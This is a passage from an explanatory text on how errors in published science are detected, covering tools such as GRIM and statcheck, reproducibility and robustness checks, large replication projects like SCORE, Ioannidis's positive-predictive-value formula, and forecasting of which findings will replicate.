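In 2017, Nick Brown and James Heathers described the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", which checks whether a reported mean is possible given the sample size. The mean of N whole numbers is a multiple of 1/N, so when N is below 100, only N of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur. If a mistake leaves a mean with an arbitrary ending, the chance that the test exposes it is 1 − N/100, or 80% for 20 people and 50% for 50. The chance is zero for 100 people or more. The test is also useless for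 many questionnaires. If 20 people each answer five questions and the paper reports the average of all 100 answers, every two-decimal mean is possible.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles, received nine data sets, and found at least one reporting error in each. Three of the nine articles needed extensive corrections. This is very good precision for a test anyone can do on a pocket calculator, and the articles whose authors didn't send data may well have had worse problems.

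A reader can't tell from an impossible mean what went wrong. In the example, one person may have skipped the question, since 19 answers totaling 66 give a mean of 3.47. The mean would then be right, and the only mistake would be failing to mention the missing answer.

The free program statcheck, by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, applies a similar idea to statistical tests. Psychologists usually report a test with three numbers: the test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend mainly on the sample size) and the p-value. The first two determine the p-value, so statcheck extracts all three from the text, recalculates the p-value and compares it with the printed one. For example, a paper might report t(28) = 1.90, p = .03. The correct two-sided p-value is .068, so a result reported as significant does not meet the usual threshold of .05. But .03 would be correct for a one-sided test,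 which counts only effects in the predicted direction. If the paper used one without saying so, statcheck would flag a correct calculation as an error.

In 2016 Nuijten and colleagues ran the program statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from papers published in eight major psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. Half of the papers with such p-values contained at least one that did not match its test statistic and degrees of freedom. In one paper in eight, a mismatch might have changed the conclusion, because the printed and recalculated values fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

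These serious mismatches were more common among results reported as significant than among those reported as nonsignificant. If carelessness were the only cause, we might expect about as many mistakes in each direction. Perhaps researchers check disappointing results more carefully, much as the orthopedic reviewers found more errors in a trial with a negative result. Some researchers may also round p-values down on purpose, and journals may be more likely to publish papers in which a mistake produced a significant result.

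In a later comparison with manual checks, statcheck detected at least 85% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct results, depending on its settings. If one p-value in ten is wrong, roughly 70% of the results it flags would be real errors, even at the worst of these rates. Statcheck's detection rate is much higher than the 29% for reviewers, but for a far narrower kind of error. The program reads only results in American Psychological Association format, and it cannot check whether the test was appropriate.

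A journal can run statcheck on a manuscript in seconds. Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts compared two psychology journals that had adopted it during peer review with two similar journals that had not. Mismatches declined considerably faster in the journals that used it. The journals chose whether to adopt the program, so other reforms might explain part of the difference. Still, most authors will probably fix a wrong p-value once an editor points it out.

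### What a spreadsheet shows that a summary hides

GRIM and statcheck catch a mistake only when it makes the reported statistics contradict each other. If an author accidentally pastes the same block of patients into a spreadsheet twice, or competently fabricates the data, the means and p-values will still agree with one another.

In a 2021 study, John Carlisle, an anesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, estimated how much difference it makes to see a trial's raw data. He examined 526 randomized trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and for the other 373 he had only the summaries in the manuscript. He looked for signs of false data, such as duplicated values and impossible numbers, and called a trial a "zombie" if he thought it was fatally flawed.

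| | With individual patient data | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|
| Trials examined | 153 | 373 |
| Judged to contain false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged to be "zombies" | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

The two groups of trials are not strictly comparable. The editors did not choose at random whom to ask for patient data, and they sometimes asked because they suspected a trial, so false data were probably more common in the trials with patient data. But this bias would have to be very large to explain the gap. If false data were only a quarter as common in the trials without patient data, or 11%, about 41 of those 373 trials contained false data and Carlisle caught six of them, or one in seven. If false data were equally common in both groups, he caught about one in 27.

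Carlisle had years of practice at detecting suspicious trials, so an ordinary reviewer with the same summaries would probably do worse. But he made the judgments alone, and nobody knows how many of the 67 trials he would have cleared after hearing the authors' explanations. His "false" category includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. Even if he was wrong about half of the 67, more than a fifth of the trials whose data he saw had problems that would be hard to find in a manuscript.

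### Running the same analysis again

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a program funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested reproducibility across the social and behavioral sciences, including economics, psychology, education, criminology and health. Its 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018.

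For the reproducibility study, Olivia Miske and 127 co-authors looked for the data behind a sample of 600 papers. The data were available for only 24%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The team then tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers.

| | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
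|---|---|---|
| All 143 papers | 74% | 54% |
| Original data and code shared | 91% | 77% |
| Data set rebuilt from public sources | 38% | 11% |

The bottom row does not mean that most of those papers were wrong, because the team had to rebuild each data set by downloading something like census records and following the authors' description of how they had selected and combined them. A vague sentence in the methods section could lead a careful person to a different number. The top and middle rows are better evidence about the papers, but authors who share their code may be more careful than those who don't, so we can't conclude that sharing would raise everyone's rate to 91%. In Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026), Gustav Nilsonne, a co-author of the study, makes the more modest claim that shared data let outsiders assess which results are reliable.

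Missing data seem to me a bigger obstacle than failed reruns, and simple arithmetic supports this.

If rerunning the analysis caught every calculation error in papers with available data, and errors were equally common in the other papers, 76% of errors would still go undetected at SCORE's rate of data availability. That is slightly more than the 71% of flaws that a single reviewer misses. The real figure must be higher, because researchers never recheck most of the papers whose data they could get.

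Data and code have become more available in some fields. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published work, concentrates on journals that require authors to share both. Despite its name, it mostly tests reproducibility and robustness. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 110 papers the institute rechecked, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, which 12 leading journals published in 2022 and 2023. In those journals, the share of papers with a public folder of data and code rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor to enforce their policy, much of the improvement came within a year.

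Many of the institute's checks begin at "replication games", one-day events where small teams work on a paper from their own subfield. The teams choose the paper from a shortlist about three weeks beforehand and submit a report afterwards. They spent an average of 13 working days on each paper, which helps explain the interest in automating the work. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) uses an AI-assisted workflow to do this for political science papers.

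The teams reproduced the published results 85% of the time. In the other 15% of cases, some of the data or code was missing, the code did not run, or it gave inconsistent results. Teams did not count a paper as a failure if they only had to fix a file path or install a missing package. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that 85% may be an optimistic upper bound for the two fields, because the sample is not random and most of the journals had a data editor who ran checks before publication.

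The teams found coding errors in about 25% of the papers, even though many of the results were reproducible. Some papers had large numbers of duplicated observations. Others mislabeled the main treatment variable for many or all of the observations, or used a different statistical model from the one they described. Not all of the errors affected the papers' conclusions. Rerunning faulty code produces the same wrong answer, so a successful rerun is weak evidence that the calculation is right. Someone has to read the code or write a new version to catch a bug.

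Some teams rewrote the analysis code in different statistical software. In 23 such attempts, they found major differences from the published results in three papers and minor differences in ten. Only about 30% of the papers came with both the raw data and the code that had cleaned it, so for the rest the teams could not check for mistakes in how the data had been prepared. The true share of papers with coding errors is therefore probably above 25%.

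### Trying other reasonable analyses

After collecting data, researchers make many choices before reporting a result, such as which outliers to drop, which other variables to adjust for, and how to measure the outcome. Two competent researchers can make different choices and get different answers.

SCORE tested how much results depend on the choice of analysis. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026), at least five researchers independently reanalyzed each of 100 claims, one per paper, using the original data and the method they each thought best. Other researchers then assessed whether the analyses were statistically appropriate.

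The team compared effect sizes using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect. When the team widened the margin to 0.20, the share rose to only 57%, even though any result from 0.10 to 0.50 would then match an original effect of 0.30.

The reanalyses matched the original studies' conclusions more often than their numbers. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

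This 24% should not be counted as errors, because when two analyses are both defensible, neither analyst has necessarily done anything wrong. If there is a fault, it is that the original paper reported a single analysis with a margin of error that ignored the alternatives. But selective reporting would produce much the same pattern, because an author who tries several analyses and publishes only the one that shows an effect will report a result that many other analysts can't find.

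Brodeur and colleagues found evidence of such selection. The original papers had a conspicuous surplus of results just past the threshold for statistical significance, as we would expect if authors or journals favored results that crossed it. The surplus disappeared in the reanalyses. When the teams changed something about the analysis, 72% of the originally significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. That share was lowest, at 45%, when they changed how the outcome was measured.

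However, the effect in the median reanalysis was 99% as large as the published one, and only three papers lost all their significant results. This is more reassuring than what SCORE found, perhaps because the papers were newer and came from journals with stricter rules. SCORE's researchers planned their own analyses, while the institute's teams began with the original code and varied parts of it, which would also tend to keep their results closer to the published ones.

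Teams with more coding experience found lower robustness, perhaps because they were better at finding weak points. If so, the 72% would have been lower if every paper had received an expert team. Another possible explanation, that experienced researchers picked papers they already distrusted, is less plausible because they were less likely than others to choose a paper for that reason.

The opposite danger is that a team that wants an exciting report can try analyses until it finds one in which the original result doesn't hold. The institute tells its teams that this is not the goal, and it sends each report to the original authors before releasing it. About 95% of the authors responded. Around two-thirds of the teams said the exchange had improved their reports, often because the authors clarified a variable or supplied data. Disagreement remained over only 23% of the papers.

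### Paying people to find mistakes

Most rechecking depends on volunteers, who have little to gain from it and may make enemies. The psychologist Malte Elson thinks it unreasonable to rely on people discovering errors by coincidence. In 2024 he and his colleagues at the University of Bern and Leipzig University launched a program called ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), modeled on the "bug bounties" that technology companies pay people who find faults in their software.

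The program selects influential papers, mainly in psychology, and asks their authors for permission to examine them. A reviewer then checks the data, code and other materials for a basic fee, plus a bonus that increases with the severity of any errors found. The authors also receive a payment, which is larger if their work proves reliable. Paying by severity gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate, so the organizers decide how serious each error is.

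The organizers planned to publish 100 reviews in four years, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*. Their budget of 250,000 Swiss francs works out to 2,500 francs per paper, including overheads. This is cheap compared with most studies, let alone later research that builds on a mistake.

The first review covered a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel about a laboratory task that measures how people stop themselves from acting. Part of the paper surveyed how other researchers had set up the task. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, rechecked 10% of the surveyed papers and found some values that Wessel had copied incorrectly. He also found a coding mistake in a figure and some papers that the literature search had missed. None of this affected the results, and the journal's editor decided the paper did not need a correction.

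The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* recounts that Wessel then asked his trainees to recheck every paper in the survey. They found more mistakes but also made new ones. Even though copying numbers is among the simplest scientific tasks, Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error somewhere and never caught it.

A later review, by Will Lowe, had more serious consequences. Eric Hehman and colleagues had reported in 2018 that police killed Black people disproportionately often in regions with stronger racial bias. Lowe found that their analysis had not properly accounted for the number of Black people in each region's population, which ERROR (2025) classed as a major error affecting a core conclusion. After a better adjustment, the link with racial prejudice disappeared, but the link with a stereotype associating Black people with weapons remained.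 ERROR recommended that the authors seek a correction, and Hehman responded graciously in public.

These two cases can't show how common errors are. Authors have to agree to take part, and those who doubt their own work or no longer have the data are presumably less likely to agree. Any error rate the program eventually reports may therefore be too low for psychology as a whole.

Poldrack found the work very different from ordinary reviewing because he was checking whether Wessel had done each step correctly, not looking for problems in the design or interpretation. An error check is therefore a useful addition to peer review. Wessel suggested that publishers could afford to pay a postdoctoral researcher $1,000 to look for bugs before a paper appears, but doubted that they would. Poldrack thought journals receive too many papers for this to work unless the financial incentives were strong.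 ERROR credits Vazire with already introducing detailed checks for errors and reproducibility at one journal, *Psychological Science*.

### Correct calculations from bad data

A study can pass every check in this section and still be wrong. If researchers put the healthier patients in the treatment group, the treatment will look effective no matter how many people rerun the calculations. A different analysis might help, but only if the researchers recorded how healthy the patients were at the start.

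A paper's results can be reproducible from its data even if the data were invented. In 2012 a paper in *PNAS* reported that customers of a car insurer gave more honest mileage figures if they signed the form at the top instead of the bottom. Several of its authors were prominent researchers on dishonesty. The data became public in 2020, and a year later the psychologists behind the blog Data Colada, working with anonymous colleagues, showed that someone had fabricated them. The number of miles driven was spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, whereas real drivers cluster around a typical distance. About half of the figures were in a different font and looked like copies of the other half with small random numbers added.

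Rerunning the published analysis would not have exposed the forged mileage data. The critics caught it because they had the spreadsheet and asked whether real drivers could have produced those figures, as Carlisle did with patient data. They might have missed a forgery by someone who knew what mileage data normally look like.

False positives can also survive these checks, because a chance pattern in a sample is still there when someone reanalyzes it. SCORE's researchers found only weak relationships between their different measures of credibility, so a paper's success at reproduction is weak evidence that its claim will hold up in new data. Only about half of the claims that SCORE retested with new data held up.

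## Repeating studies with new data

A chance pattern in one sample is unlikely to appear in another, so replication is the main check on false positives. It also tends to take more work than the other checks, because researchers have to rerun the study or find a second data set that can answer the same question.

### Designing a replication

A paper may report dozens of results, so the first step is to choose which claim to test. In large projects the organizers usually choose it in advance, so that a team can't pick whichever result looks weakest. The Center for Open Science's *Replicability Project*, which is retesting claims about health behavior from papers published between 2015 and 2024, does not let teams change the claim.

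The team then asks the original authors for their questionnaires, images or other materials. No study can be copied exactly, and a close copy is sometimes a bad test. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), the replication part of SCORE, gives the hypothetical example of a 2009 study of American politics that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the claim was about Obama or about leaders in general, and the original paper may not make this clear. SCORE asked its teams for a "good faith" test of the claim, even if that meant changing the method.

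Next, the team chooses a sample size. The health project requires 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Power depends on how large the effect is, and teams usually take that figure from the original paper, which may have overstated it. Suppose a paper reports a correlation of 0.25. A replication would need about 164 people to have 90% power to detect it. If the true correlation is half as large, 164 people give only 36% power, and the team would need about 670 to reach 90%.

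As in stage 1 of a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the team collects any data. In SCORE, the reviewers included at least one original author if any agreed to take part. The team then registers the approved plan publicly, a step called preregistration, so readers can tell if the team later changes the analysis.

The plan also has to define success. Most projects require a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. This rule is easy to apply but can be misleading. If the original p-value was .04 and the replication's is .06, the replication counts as a failure even though the two studies may have found nearly the same effect.

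### The probability that a positive finding is true

How far a replication should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the claim was to be true beforehand. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the probability that a statistically significant finding is true, which he calls its positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

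- R is the number of true hypotheses that a field tests divided by the number of false ones.
- β is the probability that a study misses a real effect, so 1 − β is its power.
- α is the probability that a study reports an effect when there is none, usually 0.05.

Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true and 800 are false, so R is 0.25. If its studies have 50% power, they will detect 100 of the true effects. They will also find effects for 5% of the false hypotheses, giving 40 false positives. The PPV is 100/140, or 71%. Even if nobody makes a mistake, almost three in ten of the field's positive findings are wrong.

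The effect of a replication is easier to see with odds. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, points out that the formula multiplies R by (1 − β)/α. In the example, this turns odds of 0.25 into odds of 2.5, which is the same 71%. If another team repeats one of these studies with 90% power, a true claim has a 90% chance of replicating and a false one has a 5% chance. A success therefore multiplies the odds by 18, to 45, and raises the probability to about 98%. A true claim has a 10% chance of failing to replicate and a false one has a 95% chance, so a failure cuts the odds to 0.26 and the probability to about 21%.

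One failed replication is therefore good evidence against a claim, but the claim still has about a 20% chance of being true. That chance would be higher if the claim had been more plausible at the start.

The calculation so far assumes that researchers report everything they find. To allow for selective reporting and similar biases, Ioannidis adds a term u, the share of analyses that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive anyway. They might drop some inconvenient patients, for instance, or switch to an outcome that worked. The formula becomes

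PPV = (1 − β + uβ)R / ((1 − β + uβ)R + α + u(1 − α))

If u is 0.1 in the example, researchers report an effect for 10 of the 100 true hypotheses they would otherwise have missed and for 76 of the 760 false ones they would otherwise have correctly rejected. There are now 110 true positives and 116 false positives, so the PPV falls from 71% to 49%. If u is 0.2, it falls to 38%.

Larger studies can't solve this problem. Even if a study were so large that α and β were practically zero, the PPV could not exceed R/(R + u), which is 71% when u is 0.1. Ioannidis (2007) gives an equivalent limit in a reply to critics.

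A replication helps because its team can commit to an analysis in advance. In the example with u at 0.1, an unbiased success raises the probability from 49% to 94%. If the replicators are as selective as the original authors, it rises only to 86%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) extended the formula to several studies in a paper subtitled *But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. They similarly say that replication needs full transparency and adequate power to be worth much. They also cite a survey of links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times had replicated consistently.

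The formula does not prove the claim in Ioannidis's title, because nobody knows R or u for a whole field. In another response, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect. But they consider the proof partly circular, because the model's assumptions prevent almost any study from providing strong evidence. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains that the model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false. A drug that lowers blood pressure by a trivial amount does not fit neatly into either group.

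With the numbers above and 90% power, the model predicts that about 66% of positive findings would replicate if there were no bias, and about 46% if u were 0.1.

### Results of the large projects

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. Of these, 97 had originally reported significant effects. The replications had an average power of 92%, so about 89 of the 97 should have found a significant effect again if all the original effects were real and as large as reported. Only 35 (36%) did, and the effects were about half their original size on average.

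The original p-value helped predict whether a result would replicate. Of the results with an original p-value below .001, 63% replicated, compared with 18% of those above .04. A layperson therefore has good reason to wait for a replication before accepting a surprising claim that rests on one barely significant result.

Colin Camerer and colleagues carried out two smaller projects. In 2016 they repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, with at least 90% power to detect the original effects, and 11 succeeded. In 2018 they repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 succeeded. To allow for inflated effects in the original studies, the 2018 teams first recruited enough people to detect an effect three-quarters as large as the original. If that failed, they recruited more until they could detect one half as large. On average, these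 replications had about five times as many participants as the original studies.

Laboratory biology has proved harder to replicate. Timothy Errington and colleagues (2021) planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-profile cancer papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough to design a replication without contacting the authors, and about a third of the authors gave no help or did not reply. The team judged each effect by five criteria, and 40% of the positive effects met most of them, compared with 80% of the negative results. The median positive effect was 85% smaller than the original. The difference in success rates is what we would expect if the original researchers had been more likely to publish a mistaken positive result than a mistaken negative one, though there were only 15 negative results.

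The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) sampled papers by Brazilian biomedical researchers that used one of three common techniques, such as a maze test of anxiety in rodents, and aimed to have three laboratories repeat each experiment. An independent committee accepted 97 of the 143 replications as valid, covering 47 experiments. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. Because the project did not select papers for their prominence, its results may be a better guide to everyday laboratory work, at least in Brazil, than those of projects that did.

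SCORE is the broadest of these projects. Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers, published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original authors had not analyzed. Counted by paper, 49.3% of the replications succeeded (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%), and counted by claim, 55.1% did. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so a typical effect explained 1% of the variation in an outcome, down from about 6%.

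| Project | What the teams repeated | Success rate | Size of replication effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 97 significant results in psychology | 36% | About half the original |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2016 | 18 economics experiments | 61% | 66% of the original |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2018 | 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* | 62% | About half the original |
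| Errington and colleagues | 97 positive effects in cancer biology | 40% | 15% of the original (median) |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | 47 biomedical experiments | 15–45% | Originals 60% larger on average |
| Tyner and colleagues | 164 social and behavioral science papers | 49% | About 42% of the original (median) |

The success rates in the table are not strictly comparable, since the cancer and Brazilian projects used different criteria from the others. When SCORE's researchers applied 13 criteria to the same replications, the success rate varied from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion. The next table gives five of the 13.

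| SCORE criterion | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The two studies combined show a significant effect | 74.8% |
| The replication does not rule out an effect that the original study could have detected | 69% |
| The replication is significant, with the same pattern | 49.3% |
| The replication's effect lies inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 39% |
| The original effect lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 28.6% |

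The first criterion is too generous to test the original claim, because half of its evidence comes from the original studies, all of which were positive. The last is very strict, because a large replication has a narrow confidence interval. It can confirm that an effect exists and still count as a failure because the original overstated the size. A reader who wants to know whether an effect exists should probably look at the middle row. Someone deciding whether a school program is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect, so the last two rows are more relevant.

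Success rates varied from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the differences could easily be due to chance, since education contributed only 13 papers. Economics has some of the best data sharing in the social sciences, so its low rate suggests that open data do not make a result replicable. SCORE selected 1,500 eligible papers but completed replications for only 164, and the choice depended on which studies a team could afford and knew how to run. More expensive studies might replicate more or less often than these.

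Early results from the health project look similar. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that 46% of its first 41 completed claims replicated.

### What a failed replication shows

A failed replication can have several causes, so researchers disagree about how many of the failures count against the original claims. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* that the failures in the Open Science Collaboration's project were not evidence of a crisis in psychology.

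Gilbert and colleagues began with the differences between the original studies and their replications. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. To estimate how many failures such changes might cause, Gilbert and colleagues used Many Labs, an earlier project in which 36 laboratories each repeated the same set of studies. They treated each laboratory's result as if it were the original and found that only 65.5% of the others fell inside its confidence interval. At that rate, about 34 of the 100 psychology replications would have failed even if every original effect had been real.

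They also argued that the replication rate depends on statistical power. Many Labs pooled the data from all its laboratories and confirmed 85% of the effects. If it had judged each replication separately, by whether the result fell inside the original study's confidence interval, the rate would have been 34%.

These comparisons rely heavily on confidence intervals, which are a poor measure of replication. In *The statistical conclusions in Gilbert* (2016), the psychologist Daniel Lakens says that the interval figure is basically impossible to interpret and that the Open Science Collaboration was probably wrong to report it. If two equally large studies measure the same effect, the second result will fall outside the first one's 95% interval about 17% of the time, because chance affects both. A replication also fails this test if its effect is much larger than the original. The 85% seems to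 come from a different criterion, since it matches the 11 of 13 effects in Many Labs that were significant in the pooled data. Some of the drop from 85% to 34% therefore comes from changing the definition of success.

Third, Gilbert and colleagues argued that badly matched replications had biased the Open Science Collaboration's project toward failure. Before each replication, the Collaboration had asked the original authors whether they endorsed the plan, and 69% did. By the interval measure, 59.7% of the endorsed replications succeeded, compared with 15.4% of the others.

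In *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (2016), Brian Nosek and 43 colleagues objected that this drew a causal conclusion from a correlation. Authors who privately doubted their results may have been less willing to endorse a replication, and the project counted authors who never answered as not endorsing. Nosek and colleagues concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings but did not yet justify either. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues welcomed this conclusion as an admission that the study gave no grounds for pessimism.

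Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2020) later tested the endorsement argument with an experiment, Many Labs 5. They took ten of the psychology replications whose plans had worried the original authors, revised the plans with expert reviewers, and ran both versions in several laboratories, with a median of about 1,280 total participants per study. Revising the plans barely changed the median correlation, which was 0.04 with the old plans and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Ten studies can't settle the matter for the other 90, but they were the ones for which the objection should have been most convincing.

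Changed settings probably explain some failures. In SCORE, 9.7% of the replications, counted by paper, found a significant effect with a pattern opposite to the original. If false positives were the only problem, chance would produce such a result about 2.5% of the time. Perhaps some effects reverse in a different population or decade, or some teams tested a slightly different claim. But Many Labs 2 (2018) repeated 28 findings with participants from 36 countries and territories, and the effects that failed overall mostly failed everywhere.

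Low power is another possible cause, and we can roughly estimate its importance in SCORE. The median power to detect an effect of the size originally reported was 99.6%. If the reported sizes were right, the 49.3% success rate would imply that about 48% of the claims were true. If the real effects were only half as large, a replication with SCORE's median sample of 545 would have about 83% power to detect a typical effect, and the same success rate would imply that about 58% of the claims were true, rather than 48%.

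Published effects are likely to be inflated because journals prefer significant results. A study with 50% power reaches significance only when chance makes the effect look larger than it is. Significant studies with that power overstate the effect by about 40% on average, and those with 20% power more than double it. When someone repeats such a study and reports the result whether or not it is significant, the estimate falls back toward the true effect, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Tyner and colleagues examined all the outcomes in 200 papers and found that 89.6% were significant, so results seem to be strongly filtered for significance at some point before publication.

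Regression to the mean can make a replication's effect smaller than the original even if neither team did anything wrong. Defenders of a failed finding sometimes use this as an excuse, but it also means that the published effect was too large, and anyone who used it to decide on a treatment or a policy was misinformed.

Finally, the replicators may have done the study badly. This is a real risk, since the Brazilian committee rejected almost a third of the replications. It is less convincing as a general explanation, because poor work would not by itself explain why results with weak original p-values failed so much more often. But the pattern does not rule it out, since a badly done replication might still detect strong effects more often than weak ones.

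Tyner and colleagues note that even a successful replication can mislead, because it may share a faulty measure or another design weakness with the original study. If a questionnaire measures politeness when its author thinks it measures kindness, repeating the study with a thousand new participants will give the same misleading result.

### A retracted claim of high replicability

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that careful methods could make nearly all new findings replicable. Four laboratories discovered 16 effects, confirmed them with large samples, and then repeated one another's studies. The replications were significant 86% of the time. When one laboratory repeated another's study, the effect was 97% as large as in the original. Neuroscience News' *Best Practices Boost Replicability in Social Behavior Studies* describes the project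 as a six-year effort with 120,000 participants. It mistakenly presents the 97% as the replication rate.

The paper credited this success to practices such as preregistration. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer checked the project's public records and found that the authors had not preregistered the analysis behind the headline claim, although the paper said they had. The researchers had originally set out to study a different question, why effects shrink when people repeat experiments. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, citing the false statements about preregistration and concerns that the authors had chosen outcomes and analyses after seeing the data. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the preregistration statements but disputed the other concerns.

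Even without these problems, the study could not have shown that the practices caused the high success rate, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way and the teams may have selected effects that were easy to confirm. Despite the retraction, there are still good reasons to expect larger samples and preregistered analyses to reduce false positives. The critics relied on the project's public records, so its openness helped them find the error.

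### How rarely researchers repeat studies

Researchers never try to replicate most studies. Matthew Makel and colleagues (2012) searched 100 psychology journals back to 1900 and estimated that about 1% of the articles were replications. Frank Mueller-Langer and colleagues (2019) put the share at 0.1% for leading economics journals between 1974 and 2014. Replications may have become more common in psychology since its crisis. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2022) examined a random sample of psychology articles from 2014 to 2017 and classed 5% of those with data as replications, although fewer than 200 articles had data.

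Given these figures, replication can catch only a small share of errors. If researchers repeat one paper in 20 and each replication has a 95% chance of exposing a false positive, replication will expose fewer than 5% of the field's false positives. The share is probably higher for influential papers, because important claims attract more attention. Researchers who try to build on a false result may also notice that it doesn't work, but they often have no reason to publish the failure.

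Researchers have little incentive to repeat studies. The New York Times (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated an AI study and did not get the original result. A journal rejected her paper for lack of novelty. A check on somebody else's work isn't meant to be novel, so the rejection suggests that journals don't see correcting errors as part of their job.

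The US National Institutes of Health plans to award grants for replicating key ideas and to start a journal for the results. Jeremy Berg, who once directed one of its institutes, called the plans "painfully naïve". He thinks they would need expensive, long-term commitments, and that a new journal alone would not make universities value replications when hiring. His second point seems right. The health project currently pays a team $750 for each replication with existing data, which is welcome but not enough to build a career on.

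### Predicting which results will replicate

If people could tell which findings were doubtful, they could spend scarce money on repeating those. One way to collect their opinions is a prediction market, in which participants trade shares that pay out if a study replicates. The share price then serves as an estimate of the probability that the study will replicate.

In the 2018 project by Camerer and colleagues, traders in prediction markets expected, on average, that 63% of the studies would replicate, and 62% did. The correlation between market prices and outcomes was 0.84. Later forecasts have been less accurate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) studied classic findings in social psychology and decision making. Traders expected 70% of them to replicate, but only 57% did, and the correlation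 was 0.43.

SCORE tried two methods of forecasting whether claims from about 3,000 papers would replicate. Replication Markets used surveys and a prediction market, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their individual estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 completed replications. The market was right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. The Center for Open Science announced 76% and 78%, but these are the tops of the ranges the paper gives for different ways of scoring the forecasts.

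When half of all claims replicate, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the forecasters clearly had some ability to predict which claims would replicate. But a forecast is much weaker evidence than a replication. Suppose a forecaster is right 73% of the time whether or not the claim is true. A favorable forecast multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 2.7, while a successful replication with 90% power multiplies them by 18. Starting from even odds, the forecast raises the probability to 73% and the replication to 95%.

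Experience may not help much in predicting whether a claim will replicate. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), beginners and experienced forecasters judged claims from early COVID-19 research. Both groups did somewhat better than chance, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for Goldman's novice, who may be able to form a useful opinion about a claim by discussing it carefully with others.

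Machine assessments of replicability have had mixed results. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (2026), Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues report on three systems they built for SCORE, one of which used a market of trading bots. None of the three could distinguish the claims that replicated from those that did not.

The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds. It judged entries by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, but the best model from each of the 15 teams did in the second. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, which covers these two rounds, the median model's accuracy rose from 51% to 63%.

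The third round used claims from the health project, and only 8 of the 15 teams beat 0.25. The models' ratings still separated strong claims from weak ones. Of the claims in the top fifth, 61% replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. The main problem was overconfidence. The models were trained on earlier rounds in which more than half of the claims replicated, and the rate in the new field was lower. Chance may also have affected the results, since there were only 41 claims.

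A funder could already use such ratings to decide which studies to repeat first. Using them in place of replications would be a mistake, since more than a quarter of the claims the models rated lowest held up.

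## How published errors are reported, corrected and retracted

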